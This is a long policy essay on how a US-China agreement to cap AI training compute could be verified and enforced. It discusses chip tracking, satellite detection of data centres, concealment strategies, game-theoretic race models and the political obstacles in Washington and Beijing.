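The surest way to prevent a chip from being used to break the rules is to switch it off. The MIRI draft uses this as a fallback wherever inspectors can't check what the hardware is doing. Switching chips off reveals no secrets, but doing it everywhere would idle equipment worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so most proposals are for ways to let the chips keep working.

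Inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras. They would then do what *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls "compute accounting". The operator records every job, inspectors check that the jobs are real, and both sides add up the hours to see whether the chips had enough time left for a forbidden training run.

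Inspectors can check a training run by repeating small parts of it. An inspector picks two consecutive saved copies of the model at random and repeats the training between them, using the declared data and code on a computer both sides trust. The result should nearly match the second copy. If a developer divided a run into 10,000 such segments and faked 5 percent of them, repeating 60 at random would give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one fake, using 0.6 percent of the original computing. But a clever developer might construct false records that pass, and Baker and colleagues list better tests for such forgeries among the unsolved problems.

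Power meters and network taps help inspectors add up how much computing an operator has done. A busy chip draws more electricity than an idle one, so an operator who reports little computing for the month can't easily explain high power use. A tap copies some of the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with what the declared job should produce. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster, but sets aside the problem of undeclared chips.

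Measurement errors matter much more under a low cap. A hundred thousand H100s at 40 percent utilisation perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. If inspectors could measure that only to within 5 percent, the operator could hide about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month, five times the MIRI draft's cap, even with cameras throughout the building. Hiding 10²⁶ FLOP in the same way would take about 19 months.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest restricting the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate freely but give the group only a slow connection to the outside. If the group writes 100,000 tokens a second at about four bytes each, it needs 0.4 megabytes per second. To train a 70-billion-parameter model across several groups in the usual way, each group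 would have to exchange about 140 gigabytes at every step, which would take four days at that speed. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to anyone's code.

### Following new chips from the factory

Very few companies can make the parts of a frontier AI chip. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the specialised packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore register each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a declared data centre.

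After that, they would need to check only a sample. Suppose a country has a million declared chips and secretly moves 10,000 of them. If inspectors look for 300 chips chosen at random, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. To have the same chance of detecting a diversion of 1,000 chips, they would have to look for about 3,000. Each chip would need an identifier that is hard to copy, or the country could leave cheap replicas in place of the chips it moved.

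Chips might eventually report their own location. A trusted server would send a chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key, but a government that extracted the key could use it to reply from a different computer. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before this would work.

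Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could control new chips today, since in the worst case they could halt production. But they don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's efforts. Many of the essential factories are in Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments would not have signed a two-country agreement. China also makes its own AI chips, such as Huawei's Ascend series, so American inspectors would need access to Chinese chip plants.

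### Looking for the chips nobody declared

Factory controls don't cover chips that companies have already bought. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other buyers, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

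Knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates ownership largely from sellers' revenue, analysts and media reports, without following individual chips, and it doesn't record their locations. Separately, Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15 percent of the world's stock. The ownership total for China also leaves out smuggled chips, so Washington would know least about the chips it most wanted to find.

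Satellites can find some data centres, which analysts recognise mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chillers beside a building that may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. However, a site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning and no distinguishing features on the outside.

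The 10-megawatt detection limit comes from one open study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The true limit could therefore be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images. With each generation of chips, a site can also hold more computing power without exceeding the limit. A 10-megawatt site filled with Nvidia's newer B200 chips would have the computing power of about 16,000 H100s.

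Finding a data centre in a large country is also harder than recognising one in a picture. If the program screened a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have 1,000 false leads to investigate. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that some American sites are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing.

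Electricity records could narrow the search, because a data centre draws power steadily day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites. The number of ordinary data centres also grows quickly as the minimum size falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A government could also refuse to share the records, or run the site on its own generators.

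### What 10,000 hidden chips could do

Suppose a government hides 10,000 H100s, about the largest cluster that satellites might miss. At 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s per chip, the cluster performs 10¹⁹ FLOP every second:

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁹ = 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours

10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁹ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

The table uses an H100's peak 16-bit speed, which is a cautious assumption for an inspector. At 40 percent utilisation, each run would take two and a half times as long.

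| Hidden H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 116 days | 3.2 years | 32 years | 317 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 116 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 116 days |

Inspectors have to find a hidden cluster before it finishes a training run. If they had a 20 percent chance of finding it in any given month, a cluster of 10,000 chips would complete 10²⁴ FLOP undetected 99 percent of the time and 10²⁶ FLOP 43 percent of the time, but would almost never reach 10²⁷. A high cap is therefore far easier to enforce than a low one.

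But if training methods improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a high cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to 10²⁴ within two years. The number of chips needed to exceed the cap in 116 days would drop from 10,000, which fill an industrial site, to 100, which fit in a shipping container. Satellites would then be almost useless, and inspectors would depend on chip records and informants.

### Six layers, three of them ready

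Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Each could in principle detect every kind of violation, so a government would have to evade all six to cheat undetected.

| Layer | How it would expose cheating | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Each chip keeps a signed record of its work | Early versions exist but are probably hackable |
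| Network taps | Data passing between chips doesn't match the declared job | Need development, and the best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Chips are busier than the declared jobs explain | Need development and computers both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report a violation | Usable now, reliability unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Staff contradict each other or the records | Usable now, reliability unclear |
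| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages reveal a violation | In use now, reliability unclear |

Chips with the right security features would give the most detailed evidence, but existing features have a poor record. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' protections, and a government could spend far more. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing just four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore see more promise, at least initially, in separate devices that technicians can attach to existing chips.

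The three layers that depend on people need little new technology. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models. If each member of a team that size had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be over 99 percent. With 20 carefully chosen people, it would fall to 18 percent. Governments would also watch those people closely, and could use a smaller team if AI did more of the research.

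A Chinese engineer who spoke to American inspectors would normally risk prosecution as a spy, so the agreement would have to make such reports legal. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, so that asking for one doesn't attract suspicion. Staff could also check parts of their employer's declaration and point out anything false.

The technical layers of verification are still not ready. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one secure device for existing chips in less than two years. On 1 December 2026, David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, judged in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools still couldn't be deployed. A treaty to pause training today would probably require governments to shut data centres and rely on inspectors and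 satellites. Better tools would later let the data centres reopen.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, similarly says that the available mechanisms "vary in maturity" and need more testing. Companies seem to want the work done. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

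### Why missiles were easier to count

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in July 1991, limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and heavy bombers. These weapons were few and large. A land-based missile was often 20 metres long and had to be launched from a silo, a special truck or a railway car.

Each government told the other how many weapons it had and where it kept them, and inspectors arrived at short notice to check. Either side could ask the other up to seven times a year to display bombers or mobile launchers in the open so that satellites could count them. Inspectors could also count the warheads on a missile while a cover hid their design. By the time the treaty expired in December 2009, American inspectors had made more than 600 visits and their counterparts more than 400.

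START could also tolerate small errors. If Moscow had hidden 1 percent of its allowance, it would have gained 16 missiles or bombers, too few to change the result of a nuclear war. Ten thousand chips are 0.05 percent of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count, but they could exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP by the next day.

Paul Nitze, a veteran American arms negotiator, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. By that standard, inspectors don't have to find every chip. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws a similar lesson from nuclear history and advises AI negotiators to avoid worst-case thinking. That is good advice for a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, which a small hidden cluster can't break quickly. It is harder to follow at 10²⁴, where missing a single site could mean missing a significant violation.

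### Hiding on purpose

The 10-megawatt limit assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. A government could put one in a mine, disguise it as a factory or generate its power on site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden clusters of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers the seabed a much less likely hiding place than a disguised or underground site, because large training runs need constant repairs. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in one 54-day period while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips.

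A hidden site on land needs those repairs too, and it needs builders, suppliers and guards, any of whom could report it. After a tip, inspectors could demand to see the site at short notice or place instruments nearby to detect vibrations from underground cooling equipment. A hidden stock of chips also shrinks over time, because chips fail and the owner can't openly order replacements.

The best time to hide chips is while the governments are still negotiating. Washington and Beijing could reduce that risk by registering large chip purchases now, under their own laws. Neither would have to show its register to the other until an agreement took effect. Inspectors could then compare each government's declarations with years of purchase records.

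A government could also cheat by spreading the work over many small sites. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described a training method called DiLoCo, in which eight groups of chips exchanged data 500 times less often than usual without making the model worse. The experiments used small models, so the method might work less well for frontier models. But if a government put 100 H100s in each of 100 containers and lost half its speed by doing so, it would still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 56 hours, and no container would draw more power than a supermarket.

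This is the main reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centres. If inspectors have tracked a chip since it left the factory, they can tell it is missing whether it went to a mine or a container. Spreading the work across sites also requires more staff and more deliveries. But for chips sold before tracking began, inspectors would have only old sales records and informants, and they might have to visit small sites.

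### What inspectors would see

Inspectors with enough access to check a training run could also steal information from the data centre, which may hold a company's best model, its training methods and its customers' data. Some sites are also used for classified work. Network taps designed to detect cheating could contain hidden transmitters, so the host government would want to take some apart before allowing the rest inside.

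Baker and colleagues suggest dividing control of the computers used for checking. If American inspectors wanted to re-run part of a Chinese training job, they would supply and guard the machine, while Chinese guards would control the room and everything that left it. The Chinese company would load its data, and the machine would report only whether the job matched the declaration. Neither side would have to trust the other's hardware with its secrets, but the Chinese side would have to make sure the machine couldn't leak information by radio or through its power supply.

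Until such machines exist, governments can either let inspectors see almost everything or keep them away from the models and leave sensitive sites switched off. Military clusters are the hardest case, because neither army is likely to accept either option. An exemption for them would have to limit the number of chips, and 10,000 exempt chips would threaten a low cap as much as 10,000 hidden ones.

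### When inspectors find something

Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis ends when inspectors detect a violation, so it doesn't specify a response or what would make it a deterrent. Baker and colleagues list possible penalties, from sanctions and export controls to attacks on the data centre. For ambiguous evidence, they suggest a gradual response in which a government asks for an explanation, investigates, demands more intrusive checks and then asks for a temporary shutdown.

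Resolving a suspected treaty violation can take years even when the evidence is good, as it did during the Cold War. In 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, and this one was far inland. Soviet officials insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space. The United States eventually refused to conclude START until the Soviet Union corrected the violation, and in 1989 Soviet leaders admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

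The delay did little harm because the radar was unfinished and could be torn down. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP before diplomats arranged a meeting, and its owner could copy the resulting model to other computers. The diplomats would have up to 116 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The governments could use that time well if they agreed in advance, for example, that inspectors may enter a suspected site within 72 hours and that its operator must cut the power if inspectors can't get in by then.

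## What each government would give up by signing

Even a compute limit that inspectors could enforce would fail if either government expected to lose more by signing than by racing. How much each would lose by signing depends on the basis they choose for the agreement and on which country is ahead in AI.

| Basis | Main cost to the United States | Main cost to China |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Can't use its extra chips for larger training runs | May never match the models American companies already have |
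| Capability trigger | Probably has to halt first | Pays for tests now and halts later |
| Use prohibition | Gives up the forbidden use | The same |
| Emergency procedure | Admits accidents to a rival | The same |

A capability trigger would probably halt an American company first. If the halt covers only the model that met the trigger, Chinese companies can catch up during it, and Beijing has a reason to drag out the talks on safeguards until they do. That gives Washington a reason to refuse. If the halt applies to both countries, American companies keep their lead until it ends, which gives Beijing a reason to refuse.

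Banning a use of AI requires similar sacrifices from both governments only if neither army wants that use. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, calls nuclear use "likely a class of one", the only military field in which both countries would willingly do without AI. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, reported by Lawder and Chiacu, would be a counterexample to McGuire's claim only on its stricter readings.

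### Several months ahead, with far more chips

Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, McGuire put China eight months behind the United States in AI. Trump's adviser David Sacks had guessed three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and Epoch AI estimated that the gap had averaged about seven months since 2023. If capability doubles every four months, as McGuire also says, an eight-month lead means a fourfold difference in capability, and a three-month lead means a difference of about 1.7 times.

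The American lead in chips is much larger. McGuire expected China to produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Chinese companies narrow this gap by buying American chips, smuggling them or renting them abroad.

A compute cap therefore makes the United States give up more future training runs than China, but it could still leave China worse off. Suppose the best American model took 10²⁷ FLOP and the best Chinese one 2 × 10²⁶. Under a cap of 10²⁸, American companies would reach the cap first and have to wait while Chinese companies caught up, so the United States would lose its lead. Under a cap of 10²⁶ that lets both sides keep their existing models, as the MIRI draft does, Chinese companies could never lawfully train anything on the scale of the American model, and Beijing could easily see that as permanent second place.

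Better training methods might get China out of that position. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a Chinese company could match the American model after a year without exceeding the cap. But American companies would be improving their methods too. The MIRI draft also restricts research into better methods, which would help preserve whatever ranking existed when the countries signed.

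A limit on the number of chips has a similar problem. An equal ceiling would not constrain China until its stock caught up, while a freeze at current levels would preserve the American advantage. Japan accepted three-fifths of the American battleship tonnage in 1922, and resentment of that ratio contributed to its decision to withdraw from the treaty in 1934.

### Talk, but sign nothing

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomes talks with China but opposes any binding limit. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that a treaty constrains only the parties that honour it. A rival can withdraw openly, as Japan did from the naval treaty, after its partners have spent years planning around the limits. Or it can stay in and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. R Street thinks an AI treaty would be prone to both because, in its view, a compliant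 research programme cannot be told apart from one that breaks the rules.

If the United States complied and China cheated, the danger to the United States would depend on how long its lead lasted. Suppose American companies stopped and China secretly continued at half its normal pace because it could use only hidden chips. An eight-month lead would last 16 months, and a three-month lead would last six. Inspectors and spies would have that long to detect the cheating before China moved ahead. China has no lead to protect it, so if American companies cheated, it would fall further behind from the first day. Beijing therefore has at least as much reason to fear complying while the other side cheats.

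R Street's argument is stronger than the precedents it cites. For most of the 1920s and early 1930s, Congress didn't fund as large a fleet as the naval treaty allowed, so the budget limited the US Navy more than the treaty did. Washington also gave up little under the ban on biological weapons. A cap on AI would be a harder test of honesty than either agreement, because both governments badly want what it would forbid.

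An emergency procedure passes R Street's test. R Street supports crisis channels and voluntary norms because neither slows American companies. It worries that finance officials, who lead the talks for Washington, will agree to binding commitments because such commitments look good at a summit.

American sceptics disagree about what Beijing wants. Dodge and Hochberg, writing in July 2026 for NIPP, an American defence policy institute, think China strongly favours arms control for AI. They believe it is behind, intends to cheat, and expects American courts to hold American companies to the rules. McGuire thinks China distrusts arms control altogether. McGuire recalls that the Americans sent technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Chinese military strategists have also argued that concessions in arms talks weakened the Soviet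 Union. Mark Beall heard the same view in Beijing, according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026). When he mentioned American–Soviet nuclear coordination, a counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

If China is eager to sign and then cheat, the United States needs better inspections, but if China would rather not sign, inspections won't help until the United States finds an incentive or threat that would get it to sign.

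### When restraint pays

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026), they argue that governments can restrain development in ways the other side can verify. Whether restraint is rational depends on how much each government values each outcome.

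Boris Babic and Brian Wong, in Fortune (2026), compare AI to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each will hunt the stag if he trusts the other to do so. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, similarly call the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma", in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only because they expect their rivals to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

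Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out what separates the two games. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. In their model, exactly one of two equal countries develops it. The winner gets A and the other gets B. If either country races by cutting back on safety, both pay a cost c, which represents dangers such as loss of control or war. If only one country races, the other still has a chance x of winning, which is less than half. A country gains by racing alone if

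(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is the value of the extra chance of winning. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20 percent. The left side is then 0.3 × 80, or 24, so a country gains by racing alone only if the shared cost is below 24. The table gives one country's expected payoff for a shared cost below 24 and for one above it.

| What the two countries do | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 40 |
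|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It races alone | 74 | 44 |
| Its rival races alone | 26 | −4 |
| Both race | 50 | 20 |

When c is 10, the country should race whatever its rival does. When c is 40, it should hold back if its rival holds back and race if its rival races. Martin and Kelly's conclusion therefore holds only if the shared danger is large and each side can tell that the other is holding back. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that condition but thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could meet it without trust.

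Much of the dispute is about the size of c, the harm from losing control of AI. *The Selfish Moratorium* traces the usual objection to a pause to a hidden assumption about c. But c in the model is the harm as the governments see it. If Chinese leaders think loss of control is unlikely, they will race even if the true harm would be enormous.

The value of winning is just as uncertain. According to an essay in Lawfare, military technology spreads quickly between powers able to build it, so a temporary lead brings little reward. That would make A − B small and restraint much easier. If a lead instead lets one country dominate the other permanently, A − B is huge, and even a large shared danger may not stop a race.

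Abraham and colleagues also extend the model to repeated rounds, in which countries earn money from ordinary AI until somebody develops AGI. When c is 40 and each country sticks to one policy throughout, a country facing a 50 percent chance of AGI in each round will hold back unless racing earns it more than 16 extra units per round in the meantime. If the chance is 10 percent, fewer than two extra units are enough to make it race. A government that thinks AGI is remote will therefore care more about this year's profits than about the shared danger. The threat of permanent retaliation can help restrain such a government if it values future income.

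### What an American lead does to the game

Abraham and colleagues treat the two countries as equals, but the result changes if the United States has a lead. Suppose the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning if both countries hold back or both race, a 95 percent chance if it races alone, and a 50 percent chance if only China races. A remains 100, B remains 20, and c is 20.

Racing alone would give the United States an extra 15 percent chance of a prize worth 80 units. That gain is worth 12 units, less than the cost of 20. China would gain an extra 30 percent chance, worth 24 units, so it would race. On these numbers, mutual restraint suits the United States, which is ahead, but not China. The United States could still end up racing, because it won't hold back if China races.

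The United States could change China's choice by making second place better. If China could count on access to American medicines, models or other benefits, B, the value of coming second, might rise from 20 to 40. China would then gain only 18 units from racing alone, less than the shared cost. The United States could also make racing less likely to succeed. If tighter chip controls cut China's chance of winning a lone race from 50 to 40 percent, with B still at 20, the gain would fall to 16 units, also less than the shared cost.

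These probabilities are invented and the margins are small, but they show why a mutual pause on equal terms may not appeal to China, and why chip controls keep coming up in talks about safety.

### Chips as a threat and as an offer

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein propose pressuring China into an agreement on the pace of AI development. They expect China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so they argue that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Chips are the obvious means, since Chinese companies depend on them and Washington already controls many of the sales.

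For the threat to work, Beijing would have to believe that Washington will carry it out if China refuses and relent if China signs. The deal would also have to offer China something better than permanent second place, or the threat would only delay a refusal.

McGuire also wants pressure, but would apply it before seeking a deal and keep chip controls out of the safety talks. He thinks closing every loophole could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. In his view, China would then accept limits to restrain American AI, and comply for fear that superior American models would detect any cheating.

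That could take too long, because any danger the agreement was supposed to prevent might arrive first. If the controls halved China's pace, the gap would grow by six months a year and take 20 months to reach 18 months. American capability would grow 32-fold in that time, at McGuire's own rate of one doubling every four months.

A larger lead might also make the United States less willing to sign. A president with a two-year lead would have less to fear from China and more to give up, though McGuire assumes that Washington would still accept limits. An essay in Lawfare, by contrast, argues that the closer the race is, the more sense a truce makes, because a truce preserves the balance of power. A close race would give both governments a reason to sign, but it would also leave each with less time to catch the other cheating.

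Pressure carries other risks. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that the American approach could provoke a conflict and disrupt progress towards global safety rules. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a single round between the two countries and finds that they end up sabotaging each other, even though cooperation would produce the most economic growth. Beijing might respond harshly to chip controls, even though they are much milder than sabotage.

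A middle course would keep the American advantage steady instead of maximising it. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests matching the quality of exported chips to the performance of those China makes itself. The number of chips exported also matters. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips, nearly twice the 1.12 million frontier chips that Epoch AI attributes to China.

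Washington has already given away some of this leverage. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) criticised the Trump administration for giving China access to advanced chips while getting little in return. It added that China didn't want the chips. That is hard to reconcile with the reported orders, unless Beijing and its companies wanted different things. If Beijing prefers Chinese-made chips, an offer of American ones is worth less than American negotiators might hope.

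### What the leaders offered in Shenzhen

Neither leader offered to give up anything specific on 19 November 2026. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that AI was almost completely good but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" and wouldn't allow it, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had taken the same line in September 2025, when he told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, as China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* recounts.

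A government that rejects global rules can still sign an agreement with one other government, and Trump had accepted the incident channel two months earlier. But a compute cap would be a robust regulation even if only two countries signed it.

China's account of the meeting includes Xi's call for coordination but no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In July, Xi had asked for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai. He is more open to coordination than Trump, but he has offered little. He named no limit on Chinese companies, and China can safely recommend restraint to the United States because China is behind.

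The United States tightened chip controls that same week. To stop China from using offshore computing power, a new Commerce Department rule would require data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get an American licence before exporting advanced American chips to customers in those countries. Business Standard links the timing to an alleged spying scandal around Nvidia that had encouraged members of Congress who want stricter controls. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials expected the Shenzhen talks to focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement.

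So the United States applied pressure, but nothing public suggests that it offered to lift the rule in exchange for limits on AI. This approach is closer to McGuire's plan than to Salib and Goldstein's, and it may have reinforced the Chinese suspicion that talk of safety is a way to keep China behind.

Refusing to sign has drawbacks too. After the September summit, Prescott (2026) warned in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that people might remember the meeting as a "fatal blunder" because both governments and the industry had chosen ceremony over action. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) had judged a sweeping slowdown unlikely but saw a possible opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

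### Votes and money in Washington

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, a post-election analysis by the news site Transformer, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

The result matters less for a treaty. If all 100 senators vote, ratification takes 67 votes, so Democrats would need many Republicans. To win approval for New START, a nuclear treaty with Russia, Barack Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons. The Senate approved the treaty in December 2010 by 71 to 26. Senators asked to approve a compute cap might similarly demand more money for military AI, which would undo part of the restraint.

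Trump could avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote on a treaty by signing an executive agreement, but he might still need Congress. A 1961 law bars the government from accepting militarily significant limits on its armaments without a treaty or further legislation, and lawyers could argue for years about whether a training run counts as an armament. The president would probably also need a new law to enforce a cap on private American companies. A Democratic Congress might pass one, but Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses.

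The new majority's strongest option without a treaty is funding. Congress could pay for secure verification devices, more staff at CAISI and a 24-hour office for the incident channel. Trump could also veto a spending bill, but he needs Congress to pass budgets, so Democrats could bargain for these relatively small sums.

Public opinion might make a limit politically easier. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (García Herrero, 2026) cites a poll in which about two-thirds of Americans oppose building data centres. Local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But many of these people are worried about electricity bills and may not care how large a training run is. A strict limit on chips would matter to investors, because it would make it harder for the largest data centre companies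 to repay the more than $350 billion in bonds they had issued by September. A cap on training alone would still let these companies rent out their computers.

American technology companies have also profited from fear of China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI used the Chinese threat to argue for military spending on AI while winning large Pentagon contracts. But Salib and Goldstein note that in September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower frontier development. This makes it harder for opponents of a deal to claim that they are defending American companies.

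Xi would have to persuade the armed forces and the officials who have made technological self-reliance a national goal, though he faces no opposition party. Foreigners can see very little of such debates, so American negotiators may not know how firm a Chinese promise is.

Congress could also make a deal harder by writing chip controls into law, since Trump could then no longer lift them in return for a Chinese signature. Congress did something similar in 1974, when it made normal trade terms for the Soviet Union depend on freer emigration. In January 1975 Moscow rejected the trade agreement it had negotiated with Nixon. The condition remained in American law for Russia until 2012, about 20 years after emigration had stopped being the problem. If Congress legislates on chips, it should let the president suspend the controls without a new vote once China has signed an agreement and inspectors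 have confirmed that it is complying.

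## Agreements that combine the four

A government that would refuse one of these clauses on its own may accept it in a package, because each clause then needs to accomplish less. For instance, models above a compute threshold can be tested instead of banned.

### Compute selects, tests decide

Heim and Koessler would use training compute mainly to select models for examination, because it is easy to measure but only a rough guide to risk. More compute usually makes a model better at predicting text, better prediction usually makes it more capable, and more capable models are usually riskier. They think compute should trigger light duties, such as notifying the government and submitting the model for tests, while the test results should determine the more burdensome ones. They would make an exception for a few precautions, such as guarding a model against theft, which compute alone could trigger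 if the developer can drop them once tests show the model is harmless.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty divides the work in the same way, and the amount of testing looks manageable. The midpoint of Kumar and Manning's forecast is about 200 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. If ten testers spent six weeks on each model, the testing would take about 230 person-years, which two large governments could easily pay for.

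The greater risk is that the filter misses a dangerous model. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training once made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, but developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training, which regulators often don't count. This undercounting weakens a filter less than a ban, because governments can set a filter's threshold low and accept some needless tests. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute thresholds as the first stage of a system in which evaluations determine whether a developer may release a model.

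The MIRI draft reverses the roles of tests and compute thresholds. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft's technical body may test new models to adjust the thresholds, and it keeps the details secret by default. If the two governments dispute a test, the cap stays where it was, whereas under Heim and Koessler's scheme they would have no decision about a model that already exists. The MIRI draft is safer between rivals, but after a dispute it keeps the ban on large models that would have turned out to be harmless.

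### Breakout time

Negotiators can also use breakout time to link a hardware limit to a capability. Breakout time is how long a party that abandons an agreement would need to reach the forbidden capability. The governments choose a breakout time, in months, that is long enough for them to notice and respond, then calculate how much hardware each can have without shortening it.

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other countries, including the United States and China, did this with uranium. American officials thought Iran was two or three months from having enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, and they wanted at least a year. Starting from natural uranium, that takes roughly 5,000 units of enrichment work. Iran's basic centrifuge did about 0.9 units a year, and the deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 of them:

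5,000 ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1 years

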